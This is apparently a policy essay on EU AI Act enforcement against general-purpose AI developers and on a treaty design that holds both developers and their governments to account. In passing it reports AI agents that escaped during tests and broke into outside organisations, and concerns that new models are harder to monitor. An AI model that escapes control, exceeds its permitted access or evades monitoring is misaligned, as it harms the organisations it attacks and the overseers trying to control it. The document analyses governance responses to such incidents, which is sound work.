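The European Commission has much stronger powers over AI developers than any other international body. The AI Act's rules for general-purpose models also bind foreign providers, and they impose extra duties for models that pose systemic risk. The rules have applied since August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026.

*欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026) lists the Commission's main powers by article. The Commission can demand documents (Article 91), evaluate a model and obtain access to it (Article 92), and order the provider to correct a problem (Article 93). It can also fine a large company up to 3% of its worldwide turnover (Article 101). Google's parent, Alphabet, had revenue of about $350 billion in 2024. If the Commission counted the whole group's turnover, the maximum fine on that figure would be about $10.5 billion.

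Mätzler, who represents model providers, writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the Commission's AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. Boursorama's *IA : après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations* (2026) reports that they went to dozens of companies, and Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reports that they covered cybersecurity, safety and copyright.

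On 11 September, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier told providers to "get their house in order". He said the Commission could restrict, withdraw or even recall models in extreme cases (quoted in Cornelißen 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*).

According to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic in November for more information about the agents that had broken into outside organisations. The Commission wanted to know how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed since. It also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor. The AI Office had found the documents that the companies volunteered insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which relays a Euronews article.

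By 5 December the Commission had announced no fines or recalls. *EU Readies First AI Act Cases Against OpenAI and Anthropic* (Faisal, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report that the Commission could open its first formal proceedings against OpenAI and Anthropic that month or in January.

Lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers the incidents. The agents escaped during tests, which the Act's exemption for research and development may cover. But the Commission's 2025 guidelines apply the duties on systemic risk throughout a model's life, starting with its main training run. If the Commission fines either company, the EU's courts will probably have to decide between these readings. An AI treaty can avoid the dispute by expressly covering training and internal use.

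### What an international body would gain

The most obvious benefit of dealing with the company directly is speed. A committee would have to go through the US government to reach OpenAI, while the AI Office wrote to the company itself three weeks after getting its powers. But the rest of the Office's inquiry has not been especially fast, since any formal case would open at least five months after the escape in July. A direct relationship probably helps most in the first hours after an incident, when someone has to order the company to keep its logs or stop a run.

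The body would also get its information from the people who have it. When the AI Office found the first documents not detailed enough, it could ask the company more specific questions, and no ministry could edit the replies.

A regulator that deals directly with a company can still learn of an incident late. 高 reports that Brando Benifei, who steered the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had found out about the Hugging Face attack from a company blog post. A body that deals directly with developers would still need them to report incidents by a deadline.

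The strongest reason for dealing with companies directly is that their government may be unable or unwilling to help, or may itself have ordered the run. The EU can act against American developers because they want European customers, even though the United States has no licensing law and has joined no AI treaty. The EU has much less power over a model that never leaves the company.

Writing to the company does not keep its government out of the dispute either. In September 2025 the European Commission fined Google €2.95 billion in a competition case about advertising technology, and President Trump threatened trade retaliation. A global body that fined OpenAI could expect the same response, and it would lack the leverage that the EU gets from the size of its market.

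### Objections to direct dealing

States guard their authority over companies, especially those they regard as strategic. The European Commission can fine developers because EU members gave it that power by treaty and their courts enforce its fines. Even for chemical plant inspections, Congress insisted on giving the president a veto. The United States and China are unlikely to let foreign officials fine their leading AI laboratories.

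Direct dealing can also give companies rights without matching duties. Under many investment treaties, a foreign company can sue a government before arbitrators, but people the company has harmed cannot sue it there. Philip Morris moved its Australian business under a Hong Kong company in 2011 and then used a treaty between Hong Kong and Australia to challenge Australia's plain cigarette packaging. Arbitrators rejected the case as an abuse of rights in 2015, after more than four years. An AI developer with a contract could likewise contest every request for its logs. It should have the right to challenge a fine, but challenging a request for records should not delay the order to preserve them.

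Governments may also supervise less. If international inspectors visited OpenAI every month, Congress might see little reason to pay for American ones. There is no good test of this yet. 高 reports that by March 2026, seven months after the deadline, only eight EU countries had told the Commission their national contact point for the AI Act. Those contact points deal with other parts of the Act, and nobody has shown that the Commission's role caused the delay. But a strong central regulator evidently does not guarantee that national regulators will be prompt.

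The last objection is that companies might capture the international body. The Seabed Authority charges $500,000 for an exploration application, collects annual fees from contractors and would receive royalties from mining, so it gains financially from the industry it regulates. An AI body would depend on developers more for knowledge than for money. The EU unit that evaluates models has 36 people, according to Stan (2026), *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*. An open letter to EU leaders in November, which Uuk summarises, warned that the Act's most demanding duties depend on providers' own declarations. It urged the EU to build the capacity to check providers' claims about computing power and test results.

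An AI body could depend less on developers by owning enough computers to repeat safety tests and by making its inspectors wait two years before joining a developer they had supervised. Any levy on developers should follow a fixed formula, so that no company could threaten to withhold its share during an investigation. These measures would cost far less than the developers spend on a single large training run.

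### Two tracks

These objections are strongest if the international body replaces the state. Under the law of the sea, the mining company is liable for its own wrongful acts, but the sponsoring state is still liable for poor supervision. If the company is party to a case before the Seabed Disputes Chamber, the sponsoring state must be notified and may submit its own statements.

An AI treaty could set up a similar arrangement through national licences. To get a licence, a developer would have to sign a standard undertaking with the treaty's secretariat, promising to keep its training logs, report serious incidents within 24 hours, admit inspectors and obey emergency orders to stop. The secretariat could fine the developer for breaking these promises, and the developer could appeal to arbitrators. Meanwhile, the compliance committee would judge the government on its laws, inspections and enforcement.

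Negotiators have to make sure that the second relationship does not weaken the first. A sponsoring state cannot discharge its seabed duties through a contract with the company, and a company's contract with the secretariat should not excuse its government either:

> Each party shall make every licence conditional on the developer signing the undertaking in the annex. The developer shall answer to the secretariat for that undertaking, and the party shall answer to the committee for its own obligations. Neither may use the other's failure, or an inspection by the secretariat, as a defence.

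The last sentence would rule out the easiest excuses. A company could not defend a hidden run by saying that its regulator should have noticed, and a government could not excuse itself by saying that it had left the inspections to the secretariat.

Refusals to hand over evidence need their own rule, because a developer and its government can each claim that the other is blocking the request. A developer that says its government forbids it to release its logs should have to produce the written order within two days. If it does, the refusal counts as the government's, and the committee can draw conclusions from it. Otherwise, it still counts as the company's. A government that says its developer will not cooperate should likewise have to show that it has used its legal powers.

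| What went wrong | Result for the company | Result for the state |
|---|---|---|
| The company deceives a careful regulator | Fine | No breach |
| The company reports an incident on time, but the regulator ignores it | No fine for its reporting | Breach |
| The government forbids the company to release its logs | No fine if it produces the order | The committee draws conclusions from the refusal |
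| The company withholds its logs, and the government does nothing | Fine | Breach |
| The government orders an unapproved run | Fine, reduced if the company reported the order | Breach |

The company and the government should each answer the first questions before seeing the other's reply. One technical team should then prepare a single account of the facts for both cases. Otherwise, the secretariat might fine a developer for hiding a run while the committee found that the regulator had known about it all along. A fine the company has already paid at home for the same conduct should reduce the international one, so that governments have no reason to delay their own penalties.

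An institution for dealing with companies may already be under discussion. Uuk reports that the November letter asked the EU to back Canada's proposal for an international Technology Stability Board for AI. Such a board could hold companies' undertakings while a separate committee of the parties judged governments, provided the two shared evidence.

If the United States stayed outside the treaty, only the company's track would apply to its developers. OpenAI and Anthropic could still sign the undertaking, as they signed in Paris, and parties could reward them with faster safety approvals. But no American licence would depend on their signatures, and either company could stop cooperating once the contract allowed it to leave. The US government could also order them to stop cooperating, and the committee would have no right to ask it for an explanation.
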